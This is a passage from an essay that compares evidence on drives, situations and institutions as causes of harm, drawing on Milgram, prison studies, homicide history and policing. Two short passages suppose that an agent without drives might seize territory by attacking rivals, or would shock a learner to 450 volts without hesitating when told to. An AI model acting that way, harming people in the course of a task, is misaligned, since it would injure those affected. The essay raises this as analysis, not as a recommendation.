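Genes are unlikely to explain Forest Troop's calm, because the newcomers came from many surrounding troops. The troop also did not seem to attract gentler males, since newcomers at first drove females from feeding and resting places as often as newcomers did elsewhere. The clearest difference was that Forest Troop females groomed new males sooner and sat near them more often, even if the males had just been aggressive. Sapolsky and Share think the newcomers either copied the resident males' behaviour towards others or relaxed because the females were friendly. They also checked whether any troop with so many females would be this calm, but such troops in five earlier studies seemed more like ordinary baboon troops. However, they followed only five newcomers to Forest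 Troop, a single troop with an unusual history.

Both sides can cite Sapolsky and Share's baboon study. Those who stress the situation can point out that males raised in ordinary troops became less harsh after joining the calmer one. Learning shapes other parts of monkey life too. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary published with the study, explains that young female macaques and baboons inherit their mothers' rank because they learn which opponents their relatives will help them fight. But the calm began only when disease killed the most aggressive animals, and competition for rank never eased, which supports those who stress drives. Sapolsky and Share also warn that the calm might not survive a newcomer who took advantage of it.

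### A drive with conditions

The evidence fits a combination of biology and circumstance better than either alone. Chimpanzees kill mostly when they greatly outnumber their victims, and the same species can be far more violent in one place than in another. A drive that built up regardless of circumstances would not produce this pattern. But the baboons still competed for rank in a tolerant troop, and the Ngogo chimpanzees killed former companions in a forest with plenty of food. Primates seem to inherit both persistent wants and ways of pursuing them that depend on the odds of success, their companions and what they have learned.

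Every animal in these studies has drives, but the results suggest which parts of primate violence might reappear in an agent without them. Fighting for rank as an end in itself should disappear, along with revenge and most brawls. Attacks on isolated rivals to take their territory might remain if the agent had a use for the territory and could arrive by reasoning at the strategy that natural selection produced in chimpanzees.

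## How far situations change the conduct of ordinary people

Chimpanzees kill one another far more often in some places than in others, and social psychologists have looked for a similar pattern in people. They put ordinary volunteers in situations that pressure them to hurt, neglect or cheat someone, and count how many do it. These experiments are the main support for *situationism*, the view that features of the situation predict conduct better than character traits do. Critics have since found from archival records that researchers staged or misdescribed some of the most famous experiments, so the case for situationism depends largely on which results hold up.

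### Milgram's procedure

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University, with volunteers who thought they were helping with a study of memory and learning. Robbins describes the procedure in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. Each volunteer met a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The two drew slips to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner", but both slips said "teacher", so the volunteer always got that role. He then saw the accountant strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

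The volunteer used a shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". After receiving a real 45-volt shock, he read out a memory test to a learner and had to press the next switch after every wrong answer. The learner received no shocks, but he grunted, protested, screamed that he wanted to get out and, after about 330 volts, went silent. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter said "Please continue". If that failed, the experimenter had three firmer phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

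Milgram counted volunteers as obedient if they continued to the 450-volt shock. Twenty-five of the 40 volunteers who heard the learner's protests through the wall did so. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) notes that this was 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted after reading a description of the procedure.

### From 1 in 40 to 37 in 40

Milgram's famous result comes from one of 23 versions of his experiment, many of which textbooks seldom mention. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

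| What Milgram changed | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer reads the questions and someone else gives the shocks | 40 | 92.5% |
| Two other "teachers" press the volunteer to obey | 40 | 72.5% |
| All the volunteers are women | 40 | 65% |
| Standard version, with protests through the wall | 40 | 62.5% |
| The learner sits in the same room | 40 | 40% |
| The volunteer holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 40 | 30% |
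| The experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 20 | 20% |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 20 | 15% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 40 | 10% |
| The volunteer chooses the voltage | 40 | 2.5% |

The bottom row, where people were free to choose which switch to use, is the most useful for the dispute about drives. One person in forty went to the top switch. If people carried a store of aggression and needed only an excuse to release it, as Lorenz's model implies, many of them should have used the higher switches. So a wish to hurt the learner does not explain the results of the standard version, although other human motives might.

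Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of the versions of Milgram's experiment and found that eight of them independently predicted how many people went to 450 volts. The strongest predictor was whether the experimenter told people to increase the shocks. It also mattered whether other teachers refused, how close the volunteer was to the learner and to the experimenter, and whether someone else gave the shocks. Using a shabby office in Bridgeport instead of the Yale laboratory made no clear difference, nor did having the learner mention heart trouble. Oddly, once the other features were taken into account, people obeyed somewhat more when the person in charge appeared to be a fellow volunteer rather than a researcher, but Haslam and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlap between the features.

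All 14 features together scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Knowing the situation therefore helps a good deal in predicting how many people will obey, but in most versions it doesn't tell us which ones. Even in the version with the highest rate, three people out of forty stopped, so the situation was not sufficient for harm. People may have different breaking points, and Milgram's changes may have moved the pressure above or below them. Nobody can check this directly, because each volunteer took part only once. Milgram also devised his versions as he went along, and recordings show that the experimenter often strayed from the script.

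### Did they believe the shocks were real?

If the volunteers saw through the deception, they had no reason to think they were hurting anyone, and we would learn little about harm from the experiments. The historian Gina Perry, who also worked on the 2014 synthesis, found an unpublished analysis of this question in Milgram's papers. Perry and three colleagues reanalysed 656 questionnaires that participants had filled in afterwards, as Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*. People who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter as those who did not. Overall, 56% of the participants refused at some point.

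The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris read the same archive differently. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they say that participants overwhelmingly reported believing the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why so many participants were visibly distressed if they thought nobody was in pain. The questionnaires are poor evidence either way, because participants who had just gone to 450 volts had good reason to say they suspected a trick, and those who felt fooled may not have wanted to admit it.

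Experiments with real shocks avoid the problem of volunteers suspecting that the shocks are fake. Caspar (2021) reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of the about 800 volunteers she had tested in studies of how orders affect people had disobeyed her, 21 of them for the victim's sake. Shocks that an ethics committee will approve are much milder than 450 volts, so giving them is easier to justify. But her volunteers could not have obeyed only because they thought the shocks were fake. Disbelief probably explains some but not all of the obedience Milgram recorded, and nobody can now measure how much.

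### What the recordings add

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy asked whether Milgram's obedient participants had actually followed the experimenter's instructions. Petrova (2026) explains in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that participants, acting as teachers, had five tasks for each shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy listened to 136 recorded sessions and noted each time a participant skipped a step or did it in a way that made the memory test pointless.

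None of the participants who reached 450 volts followed the procedure throughout. They always pressed the switch, but on average they broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences. Those who eventually refused broke the rules in 30.6% of sequences before they quit, and Robbins notes that seven of them made no mistakes. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was still shouting, so that he could not hear it and was bound to fail and receive another shock. Obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, and disobedient participants in 9.4%.

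The experimenter seldom corrected any of this. Kaposi and Sumeghy think his silence told participants that only the shocks mattered, and that it worked as a form of coercion. Sound recordings can't establish this, since people may also have skipped steps because they were frightened or wanted the session to end. Still, the participants' conduct is hard to reconcile with the view that those who obeyed were dutifully helping a scientific project, because participants who cared about the memory test would have made sure the learner could hear the questions.

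### Three explanations and a fourth

Milgram explained his participants' obedience by proposing that people under an authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people do harm when they identify with an authority who presents it as virtuous. Milgram's experimenter presented it as serving science. In *Shock Treatment*, a restaging of Milgram's experiment, whether people complied or resisted depended on whether they identified more with the experimenter or the learner. A third explanation is that Milgram's participants continued because they did not think anyone was being harmed.

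Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz compared these explanations with what 46 obedient participants said in interviews straight after the experiment. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that about 72% said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed, and just under 60% said they had been following instructions. Fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment, which seems to count against the identification account. The most common answer, however, covers two different beliefs: that the shocks were fake, and that the experimenter would keep them safe. One man who said, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me," held the second belief, which is closer to Milgram's account than to disbelief.

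No participant continued after Milgram's experimenter used the fourth and firmest of his phrases, which told them they had no choice. This is hard to explain if people were simply submitting to orders. In The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, Kaposi reports from 140 recordings that the experimenter used the mildest phrase far more often than the others, and that it almost always worked. When he tried to argue, people tended to leave. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram on this point in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They argue that a polite request from someone in charge can work as an order, and that the fourth phrase contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked.

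Grzyb and Dolinski also tested Milgram's idea in Poland by trying to make people feel more responsible. Forty participants spent eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, while another forty only tested him. For ethical reasons, the session stopped at 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum. Of those who only tested the learner, 90% reached 150 volts, compared with 77.5% of those who had taught him first. With so few people, this gap could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The experimenter had to urge on those who had taught the learner more often, which is weak evidence that responsibility matters. The experiment is better evidence that high obedience was not limited to America in the 1960s. In an earlier Polish experiment described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 90% of participants also went to the highest level available.

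Grzyb and Dolinski also mention evidence against the idea that people obey because they identify with science. In one study, people obeyed just as often when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test. Supporters of the identification account could say that participants identified with the experimenter himself, or simply with being a good volunteer, but broadening the account in this way makes it harder to test.

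A fourth explanation is that people obey to avoid a confrontation. Milgram noticed that participants were afraid of seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped in front of the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski report that an average of 11.25% went to the end in versions where people could stop without confronting him, against 54.61% in versions where they could not. Those versions also differed in other ways, so confrontation may not account for the whole gap. The explanation still fits the low rates when the experimenter was absent or people chose the voltage themselves, and it does not require them to have believed in anything.

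Different explanations among these can be true of different people, or of the same person at different moments. Under all of them, almost nobody seems to have shocked the learner out of anger or for pleasure.

### Two prisons

Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment seemed to show that people will mistreat others without being ordered to. In 1971 he divided students at random into guards and prisoners in a makeshift jail at the university. He planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days, because guards were humiliating prisoners and some prisoners had broken down. Zimbardo and his colleagues wrote that the guards' aggression was "emitted simply as a natural consequence" of wearing the uniform.

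In 2019, the French researcher Thibault Le Texier published a very different account based on the archives. He showed that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that nobody had told them they were subjects of the experiment too. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) lists boredom, fear, arbitrariness and loss of privacy among the feelings the guards were supposed to create. The coaching also covered blindfolds and strip searches. Zimbardo later compared the study to a Greek drama.

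The guards in the Stanford prison experiment did treat prisoners harshly, and some went well beyond what anyone had asked. But the experiment can't show that a role by itself makes people cruel, because the people in charge had asked for harsh treatment. In this respect it resembles Milgram's standard experiment, in which participants were told to increase the shocks, more than his version in which they chose the voltage themselves.

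Haslam and Reicher ran a similar prison study with the BBC in 2001, but did not coach the guards. The guards were reluctant to use their power, the prisoners broke out of their cells, and the two groups set up a commune that was supposed to be equal. Lönnqvist rightly cites this as a counterexample to Zimbardo's account. However, the commune soon ran into trouble, and some participants were planning a new and much harsher regime when the researchers ended the study. People in a prison can evidently organise themselves in several ways, and a group's failure to govern itself may be more dangerous than the roles its members are assigned. This is only a suggestion, because the study involved one small group of men who were being filmed for television.

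### Rival camps

Muzafer Sherif's Robbers Cave experiment, unlike the two prison experiments, made people compete for something scarce. In 1954 Sherif took 22 boys of about eleven to a summer camp in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and set up a tournament with prizes for the winners only. The boys insulted one another, burned flags and raided cabins. Sherif then gave them problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a broken water supply, and the hostility faded.

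As reported, Sherif's camp experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the situation, because the same boys fought when only one group could win and made peace when the groups needed each other. But Perry found in Sherif's archives that his staff had helped provoke the conflict. According to Lönnqvist's summary of her findings, staff destroyed property and blamed it on the other group, and the official publications left this out. At an earlier camp, in 1953, the boys had resisted attempts to turn them against each other, and Sherif said little about it.

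Besides the tournament, the boys at Robbers Cave had what looked like evidence that the other side had attacked them, a motive closer to Hobbes's distrust than to competition. The 1953 camp suggests that rivalry for prizes may not be enough to cause conflict without such distrust, at least among boys who have already made friends. It also shows the danger of relying on the case in which conflict broke out.

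### A man in a doorway

In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment that has been central to the argument about character, although it studied neglect, which is not harmful conduct in the sense used here. They asked students at a seminary in Princeton to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after two religious men have passed him by. On the way, each student came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

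Darley and Batson told some of the students that they had plenty of time, and 63% of this group offered help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were already late. The students' reasons for being religious did not predict who would stop. The topic of the talk had no statistically significant effect either, though 53% of those due to speak about the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of the others. With only 40 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

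Philosophers found the result so striking because hurry is a trivial pressure compared with an experimenter's orders, and the students had chosen a profession that values compassion. But a late student also had a duty to the people waiting for him, so he may have been torn between two obligations rather than indifferent to the man. Some students may hardly have noticed the man.

### Forty-five tests of competition

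The structural argument is about rivalry rather than obedience or hurry, and until recently experiments on it gave conflicting results. In one well-known study, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Studies with other designs did not always find such an effect. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tried to settle the matter in *Competition and moral behavior* by having many teams each design their own experiment to test whether competition affects moral behaviour.

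Huber and colleagues randomly selected 50 of the 95 research teams that had submitted designs, and 45 of those teams delivered working experiments. Each experiment had one version with competition and one without. Huber and colleagues recruited 18,123 people online and randomly assigned each person to one version of one experiment. The teams registered their designs and analyses in advance, and every result counted, so nobody could leave out a disappointing one.

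Competition made people behave slightly worse. The average effect was −0.086 in units of Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread among individuals. If we randomly picked one person who had been competing and one who had not, the one who had not would behave better about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.144 to −0.027, so the effect is probably not zero, but even −0.144 would be small.

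The effect of competition varied widely between experiments. Competition clearly worsened conduct in four experiments and clearly improved it in one, and most of the rest were inconclusive. Some of this variation would arise by chance, because each experiment had only about 400 participants. But Huber and colleagues estimate that nearly three quarters of it came from differences between the designs. The true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in roughly three designs out of ten.

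Three examples show how differently the teams understood the question:

- In one experiment, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10 pence per correct answer. Those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. The measure was how much they exaggerated.
- In another, people moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.
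- A third gave out symbolic medals for encoding words, and then let people raise or lower the payments of others in their group at a small cost to themselves.

Cheating helps a competitor win in the puzzle experiment. In the other two, the contest ends before the moral choice begins, so any effect has to come from a change of mood or attitude. The structural argument predicts harm mainly in the first case, where people gain by harming others. Huber and colleagues coded the designs for this difference and found no clear effect, but warn that they had little statistical power to detect one. They also coded whether the contest offered money and whether the measure was cheating, generosity or donations. Together, these features explained only 6.4% of the variation between designs. Teams also differed in many smaller choices, such as the task, the stakes and the wording, which may matter in combination.

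The result counts against the view that competition as such corrupts people, but much less against Fearon's or Waltz's argument. The participants were strangers competing online for small sums or symbolic medals, and none of them risked losing a livelihood or had reason to fear what a rival might do next. Huber and colleagues say that the average should be treated with caution outside such settings. They also found that the evidence of harm came only from the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower, although the ratings did not reliably predict the size of the effect.

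### Do character traits explain little?

In 1999 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from Milgram's and Darley and Batson's results that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. Most people in the same situation would have pressed the switches or hurried past the groaning man, so we learn little about someone from seeing him do so. If we conclude that he is cruel or callous, we make what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Harman based his conclusion on how readily we make this error.

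Doris made the argument more carefully in *Lack of Character* (2002). He reasoned that if people had broad traits such as compassion, they would act compassionately across many situations. But small, morally irrelevant changes in a situation alter what people do, and measures of a trait rarely correlate with conduct in a particular situation at more than about 0.3. Doris accepted that people have narrower traits, such as reliably telling the truth to friends or reliably lying on tax returns, and that the same person may have both.

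The effects of situations are not usually stronger than a correlation of 0.3. In 2003, F. D. Richard and two colleagues combined the results of more than 25,000 studies in social psychology and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.21. If half of all people do something, a correlation of 0.2 means that about 60% do it in one group and 40% in another. Traits and situations therefore predict single acts about equally well, and neither predicts them very well. The effect of competition in Huber's project was unusually weak, at about 0.04. The experiments Harman relied on found unusually strong effects, with correlations of about 0.4 as calculated by the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer, so looking only at famous cases like these leads people to overestimate the influence of situations.

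William Fleeson's work explains how a trait can be real and still predict single acts badly. In research published in 2001, he asked people several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they had been acting in the last hour or so. The same person might be talkative at lunch and silent by three o'clock, and most people covered nearly the whole range of each trait. But each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next.

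A trait can predict what someone will do on a single afternoon very poorly and still predict what they will do over a year very well. Suppose that a person's behaviour on any one occasion correlates at only 0.2 with their behaviour on any other. If we average 40 occasions and compare the result with the average of another 40, the correlation rises to 40 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 0.91, because the variations between occasions largely cancel out.

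Doris can fairly reply that Fleeson's participants were describing ordinary days, in which most people see the same family and colleagues regularly, so part of the stability may come from their surroundings. Stable talkativeness also does not show that compassion is stable, and someone who is usually kind can still do another person terrible harm. Nevertheless, Harman's stronger claim does not follow from the evidence, because the experiments he cites compare groups on a single occasion, where traits should predict behavior least well.

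Good traits can also lead people to do harm in some situations. When Laurent Bègue and colleagues recreated Milgram's procedure as a French game show, agreeable and conscientious people, who are the most likely to cooperate with a host and finish a task, tended to give stronger shocks. Disposition and situation interact here, because the same disposition that makes someone a considerate neighbour can make them follow harmful orders. We therefore cannot permanently sort people into the safe and the dangerous.

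### The motives nobody could remove

Every participant in these experiments had human drives, including a fear of embarrassment. Milgram could change the situation, for example by moving the learner into the next room, but he could not test people who lacked that fear. If it kept participants pressing the switches, an agent without it might find it easy to stop.

Sympathy is as much a part of human nature as fear, and it probably explains why fewer people went to 450 volts when they had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. An agent that felt neither dread of the experimenter nor pity for the learner might also find it easy to continue, because it would have nothing to weigh against its instructions except any goals and limits its makers had given it. It might have no reason to press any switch if it could choose the voltage, but if told to finish the memory test, it would probably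 read every question clearly and might go to 450 volts without hesitating.

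## How violence and rule-breaking change when institutions change

Milgram changed his volunteers' situation for about an hour, while police forces, courts and prisons change the situation of whole populations for decades. Records from these institutions show how much harm people with the same biology do under different rules. But governments don't assign institutions at random, so every case below has at least one rival explanation.

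### Six centuries of killing

The longest record covers homicide in Europe. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collects about 390 estimates of homicide rates from before national statistics existed, which historians had worked out from coroners' rolls, indictments and lists of banished men. A homicide rate is the number of killings per 100,000 people per year. In 1278, for example, royal judges in London recorded 145 killings from the previous 25 years or so, or roughly six a year. If the city had 40,000 inhabitants, its rate was about 15.

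The average European homicide rate fell from 41 per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century to 11 in the seventeenth and 1.4 in the twentieth, but different regions became peaceful at very different times.

| Period | England | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 3 | 12* |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
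| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

*Fewer than five estimates.

Early courts missed many killings, perhaps nine in ten in Amsterdam, which would make the true fall in homicide larger than the recorded one. Better medicine exaggerates the fall by saving people whose wounds would once have killed them, but it made little difference before the late nineteenth century, when most of the fall was over. The medieval figures are the weakest. An often-cited rate of 110 per 100,000 for Oxford in the 1340s amounts to six or seven killings a year in a town of about 6,000 people, and the historian who calculated it left out two quieter years. Newer population estimates for Hertfordshire cut its late sixteenth-century rate from 4.4 to 1.4. But even historians who reject the medieval figures see a decline in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in well-documented places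 such as Stockholm.

That decline was very fast by evolutionary standards. Scandinavia's homicide rate fell from 24 to 3 in about a century, or four generations. In *Western Europe state formation and genetic pacification* (2015), the anthropologist Peter Frost and the population geneticist Henry Harpending nevertheless suggest that states made the population genetically less violent by executing violent men. Marginal Revolution's *Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* (2015) quotes their calculation for England between 1500 and 1750, when the homicide rate fell about tenfold. Courts and rough justice killed 1 to 2% of men in each generation. If these were the most violent men, the remaining men's average propensity for violence would be 0.027 to 0.049 standard deviations below the whole generation's. Frost and Harpending estimate that the fall in homicide required a difference of 0.08.

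Even on these generous assumptions, executions account for at most a little over half of the selection needed. Marginal Revolution objects that many of the executed men probably had children first. English courts also hanged many thieves, who were not necessarily especially violent. Selection may have contributed something over the centuries, but genetic change cannot explain why homicide rates across western Europe rose again after the 1950s, or why, according to *Unravelling the Homicide Drop*, the European average has fallen by 37% since the 1990s. Nor can it explain the fall in Finland's rate, which *Forensic psychiatry in Finland* puts at above 60 in 1918, as the country emerged from civil war, and 1.11 in 2017.

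It is harder to say which change in people's surroundings mattered. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in the 1930s that self-control became more useful as kings took over the use of force and trade made people depend on more strangers. In his account, knights became courtiers, and their manners spread to other classes. Eisner finds some support for this in differences in violence between classes. Nobles made up about 4% of the population of fourteenth-century Venice but 22% of those recorded for assault. In Amsterdam, wealthy citizens seem to have given up violence after 1620, while poorer men kept fighting with knives.

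But Eisner also warns that scholars devised most of these theories after seeing the trend. The increase between 1960 and 1990 is hard to explain with any theory based on state power, since western European states were hardly weaker in 1990 than in 1960. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner suggests that changing ideals of how to live may explain both the long decline and the later rise. Homicide rates also leave out killings in war. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* cites research that found more wartime atrocities in societies with states, possibly because many of the states in the sample were autocratic.

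### Police forts and penalty minutes

In the late nineteenth century, the Mounties built a series of forts on the Canadian prairies, arriving before the settlers in some places and after them in others. Near the forts, they enforced contracts and protected property. Settlers further away had to protect themselves, which gave them a reason to build a reputation for retaliating.

In The New York Times' *Canada's History of Violence* (2015), the economist Pascual Restrepo compares settlements near police forts with remote ones. There are no homicide statistics for the settlement period, so he uses the 1911 census, in which remote settlements had more widows than widowers. Men there were evidently dying young. Restrepo suspects homicide, though dangerous work would also leave widows. More direct evidence comes from 2014, when communities that had been at least 62 miles from a fort had 45% more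 homicides and 55% more violent crimes per head than communities closer in, even after he allows for population and urbanisation. By then the police had covered the whole region for generations.

The Mounties did not choose the sites of their forts at random, and places far from a fort may differ in other ways that still matter, such as poverty or isolation. Restrepo therefore looked at people who had left. He counted the minutes that 737 professional ice hockey players born on the prairies spent off the ice for breaking the rules between 1980 and 2007. Players from areas beyond the Mounties' reach averaged about 1.4 penalty minutes a game, compared with about 1 for the others. The gap remained when he compared players on the same team and in the same position and allowed for age, experience, height and weight.

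The hockey comparison is the first of the two tests, with different agents in the same situation. Poverty or poor policing in a player's home town cannot directly affect him during a match in Boston. They could still have affected who became a professional, if scouts in remote areas mostly noticed the toughest boys. Families who liked to settle their own quarrels might also have chosen to live far from the police, and passed on their temperament through genes or upbringing. This second explanation does not easily account for a finding in Restrepo's abstract, which appears in Past Speaks' *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace* (2015), that where the police were strong during settlement, they displaced violent cultures that immigrants had brought with them. The finding suggests that the players' extra aggression is a learned disposition rather than a stronger drive.

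*Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* finds a similar pattern south of the border, in data on more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts, and violent deaths ceased when state institutions arrived. The study uses mine discoveries to predict where settlers came early, which partly addresses the possibility that violent people chose lawless places. But state institutions also removed tribes and confined them to reservations, so deaths may have ceased partly because the tribes had already been defeated. In Canada, too, the Mounties helped confine Indigenous people to reserves, and none of Restrepo's figures measure this coercion.

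### Guns and village courts

The Enga of the Papua New Guinea highlands fought their wars with bows and arrows until 1990, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner used to watch from a hill. Then young men acquired shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, and clans began hiring gunmen known as "Rambos". In *Toward peace*, Wiessner and Pupu compiled records of 501 wars fought since then and 129 customary court sessions. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives the average number of deaths.

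| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

The first rise is a fairly clear example of the effect of a changed situation. Human nature in Enga was the same in 1991 as in 1989, and so were most of the reasons for fighting, such as stolen pigs, rapes and killings to avenge. The guns made killing easier and changed who was in charge. When one elder tried to settle a conflict in the old way, young men with rifles told him that his day had come and gone.

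The later fall is harder to interpret. In village courts, local magistrates mediate between clans and arrange compensation, usually in pigs. These courts heard cases that the state's district courts had failed to resolve, and 98% of those cases ended in a compensation order, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate one. In the district courts, 90% of cases ended without a fine or jail, often because witnesses did not appear. As in the arrangements Ostrom studied, the people who apply the rules in village courts know the people who must live by them.

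The number of wars rose until about 2009, but people stopped them sooner than before. The share of wars with five deaths or fewer rose from 23% in the early 1990s to 74% in 2006–2010, and few wars started in 2010 and 2011.

The village courts cannot be the whole explanation, because they existed throughout the worst years. The state set them up in 1974 and added a branch for tribal wars in 1982. Wiessner says people first became exhausted by war, then took their disputes to the courts and used Christianity to support the peace. No comparable group of clans was equally exhausted but without courts, so nobody can say how much exhaustion, the courts and Christianity each contributed. Most likely, the courts gave people who already wanted to stop fighting a way to do so without looking weak.

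Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that the peace might not last, citing a growing number of discontented young men, conflict over mining and gas, and a population becoming too large for kinsmen to keep paying one another's compensation. Large-scale fighting later returned, and in February 2024 one clash near Wapenamanda, in Enga, killed dozens of men.

### El Salvador's prisons

El Salvador's recorded homicide rate fell about eightyfold between 2015 and 2025. The country had 6,656 homicides in 2015, or 106.3 per 100,000 people, and 82 in 2025, or 1.3 per 100,000, according to a BBC report summarised by Delgado (2026) in *From World's Most Dangerous Nation to Safest in the Americas*. In July 2026, President Nayib Bukele publicised a new low of 0.90, according to *El Salvador Records Lowest Homicide Rate in Its Modern History* (2026), published on the pro-government website El Salvador in English.

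El Salvador's government credits its campaign against street gangs for the fall in homicides. After gangs murdered 87 people in less than 72 hours in March 2022, congress declared a state of exception that suspended some constitutional rights, and the police and army made mass arrests. The Polish research institute PISM reports that the country had 119,000 prisoners by early 2025, or 1.9% of its population.

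The dates do not fit the government's account very well. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 El Salvador* (2026) puts the homicide rate for 2021 at 18.1, so more than four fifths of the fall since 2015 came before the state of exception. The rate had already roughly halved by the time Bukele took office in 2019. PISM says the killings of March 2022 followed the collapse of an informal pact between the gangs and the government, which Bukele denies making. If the pact existed, part of the earlier fall may have come from gang leaders ordering their members to kill less. The arrests can still account for much of the drop of over 90% in four years, from 18.1 to 1.3.

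Critics also dispute El Salvador's homicide count. ABC News' *El Salvador closes 2024 with a record low number of homicides* notes that the official total of 114 left out five suspected gang members killed in shootouts with security forces. Including them would raise the 2024 rate only from 1.9 to about 2.0 per 100,000 people. Including deaths in custody could make a larger difference. Rights groups have recorded hundreds since 2022, though not all of these were killings. An extra hundred deaths in 2025 would more than double that year's total, but the rate would still be a small fraction of the 2015 rate.

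Mass imprisonment can reduce killing in two ways. It can deter people who are still free, which would be a change in conduct under new rules, or it can remove the people most likely to kill. Removal is closer to what happened to the Forest Troop baboons, whose most aggressive males died of tuberculosis. The homicide rate does not distinguish between deterrence and removal, and the difference will matter if the prisoners are ever released.

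An institution strong enough to stop gangs from coercing people can also coerce them itself. Locking up innocent people is harmful conduct as defined here, so the loss of rights is part of the result. By late 2024 Bukele had said that 8,000 of those arrested were innocent and had been freed. In October 2026 Periódico Zócalo's *Casi 82 mil detenidos en la “guerra” antipandillas de El Salvador* put the number detained under the state of exception at 93,000, of whom nearly 82,000 had not had a trial. La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos* reports that rights groups object to the government holding prisoners incommunicado. Rivera's (2026) *Los rostros de las primeras condenas a cadena perpetua en El Salvador* reports that the first trials under harsher laws passed in April 2026 have ended in life sentences for at least 14 people. Salvadorans are much less likely to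 be killed by a gang than they were in 2015, but their risk of spending years in prison without a conviction is much higher.

### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

None of these cases separates the effect of enforcement from the effect of habit. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel separated the two in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), using parking tickets. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. They all worked in the same few streets and faced no penalty, so any differences in their behavior had to come from the diplomats or their missions.

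Between 1997 and 2002, Kuwait's diplomats in New York averaged nearly 250 unpaid parking tickets each per year, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. Diplomats from countries that scored badly on surveys of corruption left far more tickets unpaid on average. In late 2002 the city gained the power to take away the special number plates of diplomats who did not pay, and unpaid tickets fell by almost 98%.

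This natural experiment contains both tests set out at the start. It compares diplomats from different countries in the same situation before 2002, and diplomats from the same countries before and after the rule changed. Both comparisons show a large effect, and the two factors also interact. Suppose one mission had 100 unpaid tickets per diplomat and another had 2. A 98% cut in each would leave 2 and 0.04. The first would still have fifty times as many as the second, but the gap would have shrunk from 98 tickets per diplomat to about 2, so someone who saw only the later figures might think norms from home hardly mattered.

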